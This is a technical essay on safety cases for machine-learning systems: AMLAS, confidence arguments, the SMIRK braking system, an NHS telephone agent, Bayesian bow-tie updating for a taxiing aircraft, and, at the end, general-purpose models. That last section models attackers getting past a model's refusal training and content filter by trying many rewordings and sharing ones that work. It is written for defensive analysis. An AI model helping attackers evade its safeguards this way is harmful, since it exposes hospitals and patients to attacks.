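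In the learning stage, the developers train many models, test them on internal data and choose one. They record each change and the reason for it in a development log. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues observe in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS, that such records are common in ordinary software development but missing from most machine-learning projects. The chosen model's score will usually overstate its performance, because it won partly by luck on that particular set of videos, so a separate team holds back the verification data until the developers have finished.

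For verification, the separate team looks for difficult cases. Suppose it films 3,000 ordinary encounters and 1,000 hard ones, in which people step out from behind vans or crouch to tie a shoelace. The detector misses nobody in the ordinary encounters and 10 people in the hard ones.

Mathematical proof can supplement such tests. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues propose DeepCert, a tool that can prove that no fog below a certain density will change the model's classification of a given test image. The proof applies only to the test images and to fog as the engineers have modelled it.

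The shuttle's computer is smaller than the laboratory's, so at the deployment stage the engineers compress the model by storing its weights less precisely. Compression can change the model's answers, so they have to repeat the tests on the shuttle's own hardware. Using the system can also reveal hazards that nobody listed at the first stage. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue, a danger that the original hazard analysis had missed.

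### From a test result to behaviour on the campus

The detector missed 10 people in 4,000 encounters, or 2.5 in 1,000. G16 allows one in 1,000. The testers deliberately chose many more hard encounters than the shuttle would normally meet, so the detector may still satisfy G16.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a formula that makes the problem clear. Let $p(i)$ be the probability that input $i$ occurs in use, $A(i)$ the statement that the input meets the assumptions about the environment, and $S(i)$ the statement that the model's output for it is safe. The system is acceptably safe if

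$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\land S(i)} p(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} p(i)} \ge AC,$$

where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, 0.999 for the shuttle. A test usually gives every case equal weight, whereas the formula weights each case by how often it occurs.

If hard encounters make up 5% of those on campus, the expected rate is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ misses per 1,000, and the detector passes. If they make up 20%, the rate is 2 per 1,000 and it fails. The threshold is 10%, and the results from the 4,000 encounters cannot show whether the campus is above or below it. AMLAS calls for verification data that over-represent hard cases, while Burton calls for test inputs that reflect the expected mix. Both are reasonable, but the team must record the two kinds of case separately and find out independently how common each is.

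The number of cases matters too. A detector that misses one ordinary pedestrian in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of missing none in 3,000 encounters, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Missing none is therefore good evidence against a much higher miss rate, but not against a rate of one in 2,000. The evidence is weaker still if the team filmed the same 20 volunteers 150 times each, because all 20 may be easy to detect.

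Burton doubts that testing of this kind will usually be enough. He looks at how failures come about, using an analysis loosely based on the bow-tie. In the shuttle's case, the developers might collect too few photographs of wheelchair users (the cause), which leaves the model poor at recognising them (an insufficiency). When a wheelchair user crosses the path (a triggering condition), the model reports an empty road (an error). The error becomes a failure if nothing later in the system compensates for it. He sorts the evidence into four categories:

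- Direct measurement of the failure rate, such as the 4,000 encounters.
- Evaluation of particular weaknesses in the model. The team could compare miss rates for different groups of people, or check whether misses come singly or in long runs.
- Measures during operation, such as the lidar brake. The evidence here is the share of dangerous errors that each measure catches, worked out separately for each kind of error.
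- Measures during design, such as more balanced training data or a narrower set of conditions in which the shuttle may run. Tests in the first two categories show whether these have worked.

The categories support one another. If the team knows that most misses involve wheelchair users, and why, it can predict how the shuttle will perform when it starts to serve a rehabilitation clinic. An overall failure rate would help little with that prediction. Burton accepts that a "leap of faith" always remains between the evidence and the claim about use, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. He also criticises safety engineers for publishing argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, and machine-learning researchers for improving individual scores without showing that better scores lead to acceptable safety.

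### Assurance deficits and confidence arguments

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for such gaps in the context of a claim, in its evidence and in the inference from one to the other. G16 has at least one of each:

| Place | Deficit | Possible remedy |
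|---|---|---|
| Context | "Pedestrian" may or may not include someone lying on the path | Define the term, then test the excluded cases or protect those people in another way |
| Evidence | The volunteers knew about the shuttle and may have walked more predictably than the public | Compare their movements with footage of ordinary passers-by |
| Inference | Nobody knows how common hard encounters are on campus | Count them |

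Putting all of this into the main argument would make it very hard to read, so the author can write a separate *confidence argument*. The author marks an assurance claim point on the GSN diagram and develops the confidence argument elsewhere. According to Burton and Herd, who take the method from earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues, the confidence argument has to establish that there are grounds to believe the assertion at that point, that the author has identified the remaining deficits, and that these are too small to cause concern.

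To check the link between the test results and G16, the company reviews a term's camera footage and finds that hard encounters make up 4% of the total, and at most 6% in any week. At 6%, they would account for 0.6 misses per 1,000 encounters, even if the 1% miss rate from the test is exact. That leaves 0.4 per 1,000 for ordinary encounters. To support this lower figure with the same confidence as before, the company would need about 7,000 ordinary encounters without a miss. It has 3,000, so the confidence argument fails for now, and the company needs to collect about 4,000 more.

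Confidence arguments can be much less informative than this. Picardi and colleagues provide a pattern in which the author lists the desirable properties of the data or model and the activities that ensured each one. In one of their examples, UK hospitals use four models of MRI scanner, so the data should include scans from all four, and the evidence is that the training set does. But the training set would meet this requirement even if it had only one scan from one of the four. A reviewer could demand a further argument that there are enough scans, then another about that argument. At some point a person has to judge that the remaining doubt is acceptable.

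When the evidence for a claim is insufficient, changing the requirement is sometimes better than gathering more evidence. Burton and Herd discuss a neural network that has to recognise pedestrians, a category the engineers cannot fully define. They suggest changing the requirement so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not. The shuttle's lidar brake works on the same principle.

Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible where the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or where the task is simple and well defined but the model is opaque. They hold that no current method can produce one when the environment, the task and the model are all highly uncertain. This seems right for claims about very rare failures, but the boundaries between these cases are vague, and Burton and Herd call for better ways to measure how complex a task is.

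### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

The most detailed public attempt to complete all six AMLAS stages may be the one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a car simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the software, the data and the safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not create it.

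SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the system examines the latest camera image.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible (pedestrians do not fly).
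4. If confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" when no pedestrian is there. The checks in the third step can only cancel braking, so they protect against ghost braking but may make missed pedestrians more likely. The detector might find a pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in the training data, but the second network might then reject the image. The remaining protection would be the driver, who can still brake.

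The requirements are commendably specific. Within 80 metres, the component must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7%. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian more than once. The last of these is the most demanding if misses are independent. With a 7% chance of a miss in each image, the chance of at most one miss in five is

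$$0.93^5 + 5 \times 0.07 \times 0.93^4 \approx 0.958,$$

which falls short of 0.99. The miss rate would have to be about 3.3%. If misses come in runs, as they may when a pedestrian has an unusual appearance, the requirement is harder still to meet. It is a good requirement for that reason, because a run of misses is what would prevent the car from braking.

The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues report that they validated it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. This work can show that a model reaches 93% and that the simulated car brakes as intended in the tested scenarios. An argument that 93% is safe enough for a road would also need a target for deaths and injuries, and a calculation linking the 93% figure to that target.

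A large test can still cover very little. The team simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, varying their speed, angle and distance, but the simulator offered only eight suitable human figures, and every scenario used one of them. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for verification. Keeping the figures separate was sensible because the detector then had to recognise people it had not seen, including the only child. Still, the 1,848 verification scenarios contain just three people, so they provide a lot of evidence about distances and walking speeds but very little about the variety of human appearance.

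The evidence on ghost braking is more limited. It comes from 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road. One of the main lessons Borg and colleagues list is that synthetic data particularly limit the value of the negative examples. A system that ignores a floating cube might still brake for a deer or a roadside poster of a person.

Borg and colleagues claim sufficient evidence for the learned component of their system, SMIRK, but only within very narrow conditions: a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. They state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Even so, the safety case is large. They also found that scoring candidate models involved important decisions about how to trade one kind of error against the other, and they advise the whole team to agree on these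 decisions.

People from the organisations that co-wrote the paper carried out two formal inspections, so these were not fully independent. The first inspection, of the system requirements, added requirements that the detector must work whatever a pedestrian's size or appearance, which is a substantial improvement. The second covered the data specification. The safety case then passed through peer review at a journal. This was an outside check, but journal reviewers decide whether work deserves publication, not whether a car should be allowed on the road, as a regulator would.

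### A conversational agent in NHS hospitals

The second case is an automated agent, deployed in National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, that talks to patients by telephone. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis at York, calls the agent Hinata and analyses it in a case study that includes an argument about data on cataract symptoms.

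Aftab used SHARD, the guideword method from the sepsis study, to follow information through a call. The analysis covers speech-to-text conversion, the classification of the patient's meaning, the choice of the agent's next action, its reply and the human supervisor's input. An early error can make every later step wrong. For example, if the agent takes "I can't see any better" to mean that the patient's sight is fine, even a well-worded reply does not help.

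The thesis derives safety requirements for the whole system, the language-understanding model and that model's data. Its detailed GSN argument traces one hazard, H-01, through all three levels. It also includes confidence arguments for the claim that the system's components together control the hazard and for the cataract data. Both are well placed, since the claim is an inference about how the parts combine and the data are context on which the tests depend.

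Aftab evaluated the method by measuring model performance and interviewing stakeholders. The findings suggest that the method helps people identify failures that depend on the clinical context and trace each hazard to the requirements that address it. The interviewees commented on the realism of the hazards, the importance of data quality, the role of human review as a safety control, and the use of a safety case for governance and trust.

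Interviews can show whether people find a safety case realistic and useful, but not how often the agent misunderstands a patient. The interviews were also not an independent audit, and the thesis's supervisor, Ibrahim Habli, co-wrote AMLAS. Hospitals use the agent, but that does not show that anyone approved it because of this argument. A hospital could get better evidence by having clinicians listen to a random sample of calls, including calls in which the agent raised no concern, and count the symptoms it missed. Sampling only the calls that the agent passed to a supervisor would leave out the patients it had wrongly reassured.

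## Can the linked diagrams put a number on risk and keep it current?

An engineer can assign a probability to each threat in a bow-tie and an integrity to each barrier, then calculate how likely the harm is. When operating data change one of those figures, the engineer can repeat the calculation. Denney and Pai do this in their 2024 paper, which also gives their rule for turning a bow-tie into an argument. They chose the figures to illustrate the method, so the results do not describe any real aircraft.

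### A taxiing aircraft and its five barriers

The aircraft steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. The bow-tie covers only taxiing at 25 knots (46 km/h) at dusk, in poor visibility, on a wet runway with no crosswind.

| Part of the bow-tie | In the example |
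|---|---|
| Threats | The controller malfunctions and steers away from the centreline; the centreline markings are not visible |
| Top event | The aircraft strays further from the centreline than the limit allows |
| Consequence | Lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway |
| Prevention barriers | Runtime monitoring; controller failover; redundancy; perception failover |
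| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking |

Most of the calculation concerns perception failover, which disengages the neural network when the aircraft has strayed too far or for too long.

In the example, the target level of safety is one overrun per million taxi operations, and the matching safety indicator is at most one overrun in that many operations. Denney and Pai also show how to write an indicator for a single set of conditions. If 10% of taxi operations take place under a set of conditions including dusk and a wet runway, a million operations include 100,000 of these, and the indicator for those conditions is at most one overrun in 100,000 operations.

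This conversion gives the whole allowance to one scenario. If the one permitted overrun happens at dusk in wet conditions, the other 900,000 operations must have none. An operator with several risky scenarios would need to divide the allowance between them.

### Measuring one barrier

In the example, perception failover fails in 8 of 32 flight tests. The obvious estimate of its integrity is 24/32, or 0.75, but 32 tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Denney and Pai represent this with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is highest where the true integrity is most likely to lie. With $s$ successes and $f$ failures in $t$ tests, they use Beta($s$, $f$), which has

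$$\text{mean} = \frac{s}{t}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{sf}{t^2(t+1)}.$$

Beta(24, 8) has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0057, so its standard deviation is about 0.075.

The aircraft then enters service, and the operator relaxes the barrier to get aircraft off the runway sooner. The network now disengages later than the design specified. Over the next 10 taxi operations in these conditions, the barrier fails 4 times and, by Denney and Pai's count, succeeds 6 times. Bayes' theorem combines the old and new evidence by multiplication. If $p$ is the integrity, the result is proportional to

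$$p^{23}(1-p)^{7} \times p^{6}(1-p)^{4} = p^{29}(1-p)^{11}.$$

The first two factors are the curve for Beta(24, 8), whose exponents are one less than its parameters, and the next two come from the 10 operations. Their product is the curve for Beta(30, 12). In practice, the engineer just adds the new successes to the old ones and the new failures to the old ones. The mean falls to 30/42, or 0.714.

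This is a fall of only about half a standard deviation, so the 10 operations do not show that the barrier has become worse. Under Beta(30, 12), there is a 95% probability that the true integrity is between about 0.57 and 0.84. Denney and Pai's prototype software uses only the mean in later calculations, though they plan to include the uncertainty.

The update also assumes that the barrier has the same chance of success every time, which is doubtful here because the 32 tests used the original barrier and the 10 operations used the relaxed one. If the relaxed barrier kept failing 4 times in 10, its true success rate would be 0.6, but the estimate would still be 0.64 after 100 operations because it includes the old tests.

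Denney and Pai also propose an indicator for this barrier. They add one standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.825, and conclude that at most 2 failures in 10 operations would validate the barrier's performance. Ten operations are too few to validate it. A barrier with a true integrity of 0.75 would pass about 53% of the time, and one with 0.6 would pass about 17% of the time. A barrier with a true integrity of 0.825 would fail about a quarter of the time.

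A test to distinguish 0.75 from 0.6, with a 5% chance of error either way, would need about 110 occasions on which the aircraft needed the barrier. If only invisible markings create that need, and they occur in 5% of operations in these conditions, the operator would have to wait for 2,200 such operations, or 22,000 taxi operations of all kinds.

### From the barrier to the overrun

Denney and Pai next update the probability that the markings are not visible. They start from Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 0.05 and is equivalent to data from 200 earlier operations. They reason that the markings must not have been visible on the four occasions when the barrier failed, since otherwise the aircraft would not have needed it. Adding 4 occurrences in 10 operations gives Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 0.067.

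With both new figures, the estimated probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000 taxi operations. The *risk ratio* is the current estimate divided by the approved baseline:

$$\frac{2.386}{1.5998} \approx 1.49.$$

The estimated risk is therefore 49% higher than the approved level. A rough check gives a similar figure. If the model multiplies the probabilities along the path from invisible markings to overrun, the markings raise the risk by a factor of 0.067/0.05, or 1.33, and the barrier raises it by a factor of 0.286/0.25, or 1.14, for a combined factor of 1.52. The other path, from a controller malfunction, would lower the overall ratio slightly.

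However, the two updates treat the same 10 operations inconsistently, because the barrier update counts every operation without a failed disengagement as a success. If the markings were invisible only 4 times, the aircraft needed the barrier only 4 times, and the barrier failed every time. The other 6 operations are not successes, so the barrier's distribution should be Beta(24, 12), with a mean of 0.667. If the barrier did succeed 6 times, the markings were invisible in all 10 operations, and the probability of invisible markings should rise to 20/210, or 0.095. The rough multiplication then gives a ratio of 1.78 in the first case and 2.18 in the second, compared with 1.52 before. A real operator would have to log each time the aircraft needed the barrier.

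Four occurrences in 10 operations should also have prompted an investigation. If the true probability were 0.05, the chance of seeing 4 or more would be about one in 1,000. It is much more likely that the original figure was wrong for this runway or that something had changed. Averaging the new data with the original estimate raises it only from 0.05 to 0.067, which makes the discrepancy easy to miss.

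The baseline does not meet the stated target either. Its overrun probability of 1.60 in 100,000 is 16 times the target of one in a million. Even on the most generous reading, which scales the target to one in 100,000 for this scenario, the probability is 1.6 times too high. Denney and Pai assume that the baseline meets the target. The assumption is harmless in an illustration, but a real safety case with these figures would fail before the aircraft entered service.

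The risk category stays the same after the update because each category covers a wide range. Denney and Pai place risks on a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of probability, and label both estimates "4D (Low)". They cite the FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2022), a safety manual for air traffic services, for the categories. Each of the three middle probability bands spans a factor of 100, so a risk at the bottom of one could rise by 49% eleven times and stay in the same band.

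However, the labels do not match the manual. Band D ends at one in 10 million, while 1.60 in 100,000 falls in band B, which runs from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. On the manual's grid, the risk would have been medium from the start. Denney and Pai may have used different bands, but they do not give any.

### Practical drift

An operator who looked only at the category would think nothing had changed. Denney and Pai want to detect *practical drift*, in which people relax safety measures for sensible operational reasons and the system seems to run safely while its margins shrink. They compare this to keeping up with traffic that is moving faster than the speed limit. Most such journeys end without an accident, but the risk is higher.

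In the last step of the example, the operator lets aircraft stray further from the centreline and applies the emergency brakes later. The integrity of emergency braking is now about 0.96, and the overrun estimate rises to about 2.4 in 10,000.

| Stage | Overrun estimate per 100,000 operations | Ratio to approved baseline | Denney and Pai's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 1.60 | 1 | Low |
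| Network disengages later | 2.39 | 1.49 | Low |
| Wider limit, later braking | 24 | 15 | Medium |

If the brakes alone account for the tenfold jump, they used to fail about once in 250 uses and now fail about once in 25. The corresponding integrities, 0.996 and 0.96, make this tenfold difference look small.

Denney and Pai give the final risk ratio as about 10, but their definition gives 15. The figure of 10 compares the new estimate with the previous one instead of the approved baseline. The same mistake could hide drift from an operator, because ten successive rises of 20% would each look minor but together multiply the risk by about six. Denney and Pai suggest fitting a trend line to the risk ratio over time, which would make a slow rise visible.

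They also insist that the operator should not change what counts as a failure after relaxing a barrier. If the design required the network to disengage at a certain distance from the centreline, every later disengagement still counts as a failure, even if the new procedure permits it. Otherwise the indicator would stay green because the operator had moved the limit.

Accident records would reveal the change too slowly. At 2.4 overruns per 10,000 operations, an operator has a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations in these conditions without an overrun. The FAA manual warns analysts not to assume that something will not happen because it has not happened before.

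In principle, Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which is change within the system, from changes in the environment such as faded paint or worse weather, but the ratio of 1.49 combines the two. In the rough calculation above, the markings contribute more of the increase (a factor of 1.33) than the relaxed barrier (1.14), so most of the increase would remain if the operator restored the original barrier. A useful report would therefore show the contribution of each threat and barrier next to the overall ratio.

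### Events too rare to test directly

Counting overruns would avoid these modelling problems, but overruns should be extremely rare. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what 95% confidence means in a test of this kind: if the true failure rate were above the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. For a limit of one in a million, the number of operations $n$ must satisfy

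$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx 3 \text{ million}.$$

An operator with 1,000 autonomous taxi operations a day would need more than eight years of operations without an overrun. One overrun would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million operations. If the engineers retrained the neural network in the meantime, the earlier operations would be evidence about a different system.

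The indicator of at most one overrun in a million operations is a much weaker test, because a system with twice the permitted risk would meet it about 41% of the time.

A bow-tie helps because barriers fail far more often than aircraft overrun the runway, so engineers need fewer trials to measure their reliability. About 750 test-track trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that emergency braking has an integrity of at least 0.996. Engineers then have to calculate the overrun probability from the figures for each barrier, and that calculation is wrong if a common-cause failure can defeat several barriers at once.

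Denney and Pai accept that people may doubt numerical estimates for such rare events, and they see the risk ratio as a partial answer. If the estimate for emergency braking is wrong by a factor of 10, the baseline and updated risks are both wrong by that factor, so their ratio is unaffected. But the ratio can still mislead if the model omits a cause. Suppose a shared fault that nobody modelled causes one overrun in 10,000 operations. The true risk would then be 11.6 in 100,000 at baseline and 12.4 after the update, a ratio of 1.07. The reported ratio of 1.49 would exaggerate the change, and the model's updated estimate would be about a fifth of the true risk.

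### Conservative Bayesian inference

Denney and Pai name conservative Bayesian inference as a method they have yet to explore. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the new evidence arrives, and few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference, described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), needs only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Of all the priors that fit the statement, the calculation uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

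A simple case shows how it works. Before any operations, the assessor is confident to degree $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$. The aim is to show that it is at most a larger value, $p_T$. The least favourable prior puts all of the first belief exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p_T$, where the claim is false but failures are as rare as they can be. After $n$ operations without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

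$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_T)^n}.$$

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the overrun probability is at most one in 10 million, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million. The formula requires about 1.7 million operations without an overrun. This is fewer than 3 million only because of the assessor's initial confidence. If the assessor were 80% confident only that the probability is at most one in a million, the formula would still give 80% after any number of operations without an overrun. The least favourable prior would then place part of its probability at the limit and the rest just above it, and failure-free operation can't distinguish between the two.

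The initial confidence therefore needs its own evidence. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) offers one way to obtain it for a learned classifier. The method estimates how often each kind of input will occur in use and what proportion of slightly altered inputs of that kind the model gets wrong, then combines the two to give the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. The researchers tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground robot, and they supply argument templates for the result. The estimate still depends on knowing which inputs will occur, as does Burton's formula for the shuttle's pedestrian detector.

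Conservative methods can also address some of the other assumptions in the taxiing example:

- **Independence.** Ten taxi operations on one foggy evening, along the same faded markings, may be little better than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may depend on one another.
- **Changed conditions.** *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that has run without failure in autumn and winter and will now run in spring and summer. The assessor states how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous, and the method limits how much the old evidence can count.

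The logs also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous action. In one of their examples, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind, but a coarse log would record four failures without their type. They find that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the taxiing aircraft, a log would have to separate needless disengagements, which cause delays, from missed ones, which can lead to an overrun.

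It is difficult to decide which interventions were needless, because when the monitor stops the vehicle, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to reconstruct it in simulation, and Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer then depends on the simulator. Their calculations leave out uncertainty about which interventions were needless.

They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a more modest approach developed by Bishop and colleagues. The company starts with a small deployment and predicts safe operation only over a limited period. Evidence from that period supports predictions for the next stage. This seems a sensible way to introduce a system whose long-term safety nobody can yet demonstrate, although people exposed in the early stages still face more uncertainty.

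### Live data in bow-ties and arguments

No operator appears to have published results from a bow-tie or GSN argument that updates itself in service, but several groups have built or proposed parts of one. The prototype in AdvoCATE, NASA's assurance-case tool, imports live data from simulations or sensors, recalculates the indicators and shows in green or red whether each meets its threshold. It can also rank barriers by their current integrity.

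Earlier slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, give a simpler rule for updating. If a barrier failed in 8 of 32 tests, the operator should expect 2.5 failures in the next 10 uses. If the actual count does not exceed the expected number, rounded to the nearest whole number, the estimate stays the same. If there are 4 failures, the new failure rate is 12/42, which agrees with the beta calculation. The rule is easier to explain, but over many short periods it will tend to make a barrier look worse than it is, because it raises the estimate after unlucky runs and never lowers it after lucky ones.

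The slides also use the estimated risk to guide decisions. If the risk rises but remains below the target, the operator can improve a barrier or accept the increase. If it exceeds the target, the operator should stop and reconsider the design. Under this rule, the aircraft in the taxiing example would not taxi at all, because even its baseline risk exceeds the target. The FAA manual cautions that in air traffic control, stopping an operation can sometimes create more danger than it removes.

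Live data can also change the colours of goals in a GSN diagram. Denney and colleagues propose rules that pass a colour up from the evidence to the claims. Under a strict rule, a goal turns red if any of its sub-goals is red. Under a permissive rule, it turns red only if at least one sub-goal is red and none is green. The strict rule fits GSN better when an argument needs all of its sub-goals.

The slides warn against rewriting arguments often, on the grounds that an argument that needs changing after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. This is a little harsh, since the environment can also change. But it is a good reason to update the figures automatically from data and leave the reasoning to people.

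*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024), from another NASA group, proposes connecting the assurance case to the software that operators already use to monitor and control a remote vehicle. Much of the necessary data collection is routine in commercial aviation. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that US rules require safety management systems to monitor and measure safety performance in service. The NASA groups would add a link from each measurement to the claim or barrier it concerns.

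The offshore oil industry has more experience keeping safety cases up to date. In the UK, companies must review them at least every five years, or after a change that could affect major accidents, and independent specialists check the safety-critical equipment in between. *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry* (Stanley, 2026) describes these reviews and checks as snapshots. The risk calculations behind them also tend to use industry-wide leak rates, which take little account of a particular platform's age.

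Stanley's alternative is a bow-tie connected to the platform's maintenance records. Bayesian updating replaces the industry's failure rates with the platform's own as repairs accumulate. Managers can see how postponing a job would affect the predicted risk. The paper describes the method's use as "pending" and reports no reduction in leaks or accidents.

After planned maintenance, the model's predicted probability of failure returns almost to zero, then climbs again. This is reasonable for a gas detector that may have failed unnoticed, because a test shows that it now works. But the model starts with constant failure rates, under which an old pipe flange is no more likely to leak tomorrow than a new one. The flange's curve drops after maintenance only because the model starts counting time from zero again, and a manager could mistake this for a real reduction in risk.

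Stanley also describes practical obstacles that any live bow-tie would face. A typical platform lists about 9,000 items as safety-critical, many with no defined safety function. The maintenance system often groups equipment differently from the bow-tie and can omit parts the risk calculation needs, such as pipeline flanges. Engineers have to match the two by hand before any data can flow. The bow-ties also usually treat barriers as independent, an assumption that people have questioned since the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Existing methods can allow for common-cause failures within a barrier but leave out those between barriers. NASA's 2023 slides also list dependencies between barriers as future work.

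## How far does the method carry over to general-purpose AI models?

The learned models in the earlier examples each did one task, such as finding pedestrians or recommending a dose, but a general-purpose model has no fixed job. The model behind a chatbot can translate a contract, write software or answer a medical question, and the company that trained it doesn't know which of these a user will ask for. Governments and developers call the most capable general-purpose models frontier models.

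### What changes without a fixed task

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a general-purpose model as one created without explicit consideration of the final system it will be part of. Its developer therefore cannot state the use, and the hazards depend on the companies and people who adopt the model. For example, leaving one line out of a summary of a novel hurts nobody, but a patient could die if the model is summarising their notes and the missing line records an allergy.

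Safety cases for frontier models have mostly avoided this problem by covering only very large harms. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. Harm from the missing allergy would fall well below that threshold, so the hospital would need its own safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but they do not count companies that build products on those systems as developers.

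The second change is that nobody specifies the model's abilities in advance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover these abilities after training, and that they can change with the prompt, further training or new tools. A hazard study done at the design stage therefore starts from an incomplete list of abilities. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw its abilities out. The hospital's supplier may also update the model without notice, so the model on the ward may not be the one the hospital tested.

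Some threats are also deliberate. An attacker looks for the weakest part of a safeguard, whereas mud lands on the part of the lens that the shuttle's monitor checks least well only by chance.

### A bow-tie for deliberate misuse

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose model over the internet. The hazard is giving the public access to a model that can help with attacks on computer systems. The top event is that the model gives an attacker help that makes an attack much more likely to succeed. The consequence is that the attack shuts down a hospital's computers and patients come to harm.

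| Threat | Prevention barriers | Recovery barriers |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker asks for help through an ordinary account | A filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers | Monitoring that finds the misuse and closes the account; the hospital's own defences |
| An attacker gets access through another company's product | Checks on business customers; the same filter | Monitoring, if the other company can identify the user; the hospital's own defences |
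| A thief copies the model and runs it elsewhere | Security around the stored model | The hospital's own defences |

The company has also trained the model to refuse such requests. Refusal resembles an active barrier because it happens while the model is in use. But the attacker is trying to manipulate that same model, so refusal is not independent of the threat.

The last row shows a problem with using one bow-tie for all three threats. In a bow-tie, the recovery barriers appear to apply whatever caused the top event. But the company's monitoring doesn't cover a stolen copy running on other computers, so a single diagram would make theft look better protected against than it is. The company should draw theft separately, with the loss of the model as the top event.

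Barrier integrity is also harder to define. Suppose the filter blocks 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in a test. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings, each with a 1% chance of success, gets at least one past the filter with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The attacker can then reuse or share the successful wording, which the filter does not stop. Closing an account after three blocked requests would reduce the chance of a successful attack to about 3% per account, provided attackers can't easily open new ones. A claim about the filter therefore has to specify the attacker's skill, time and number of accounts.

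### The top of the argument

Denney and Pai's rule, applied to the first threat, gives these goals:

| Goal | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Attacks that the model has helped shut down hospital computers no more often than the target allows | M2, M3 |
| M2 | Account monitoring and the hospitals' defences are operational and effective | Exercises with simulated attacks |
| M3 | The model gives an attacker substantial help no more often than stated | M4, M5 |
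| M4 | The filter is operational and effective against attackers of a stated skill, with stated time and accounts | Attempts by skilled testers to get past it |
| M5 | Attackers seek such help no more often than stated | None that is reliable |

The shuttle's engineers could support the equivalent of M5 with a year of roof-sensor readings, because winter evenings are similar from year to year. Past attacks on an AI model are a less reliable guide to future ones, because attackers respond to what the model can do. A more capable model will attract people who had no use for the old one, and one publicised success may attract many more.

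The company could instead assume that an attack will happen. M1 would then no longer be about frequency, and might instead be the claim that the model adds at most a stated amount to what such an attacker could achieve without it. OpenAI's framework uses this kind of comparison for chemical and biological weapons, based on how much the model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021.

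Fixing the comparison year is sensible because, if every company compared its new model with its competitors' latest models, each could truthfully claim to add very little risk while the total kept growing. Comparing a runway risk with the previous estimate instead of the approved baseline is the same mistake.

### Inability, safeguards and other arguments

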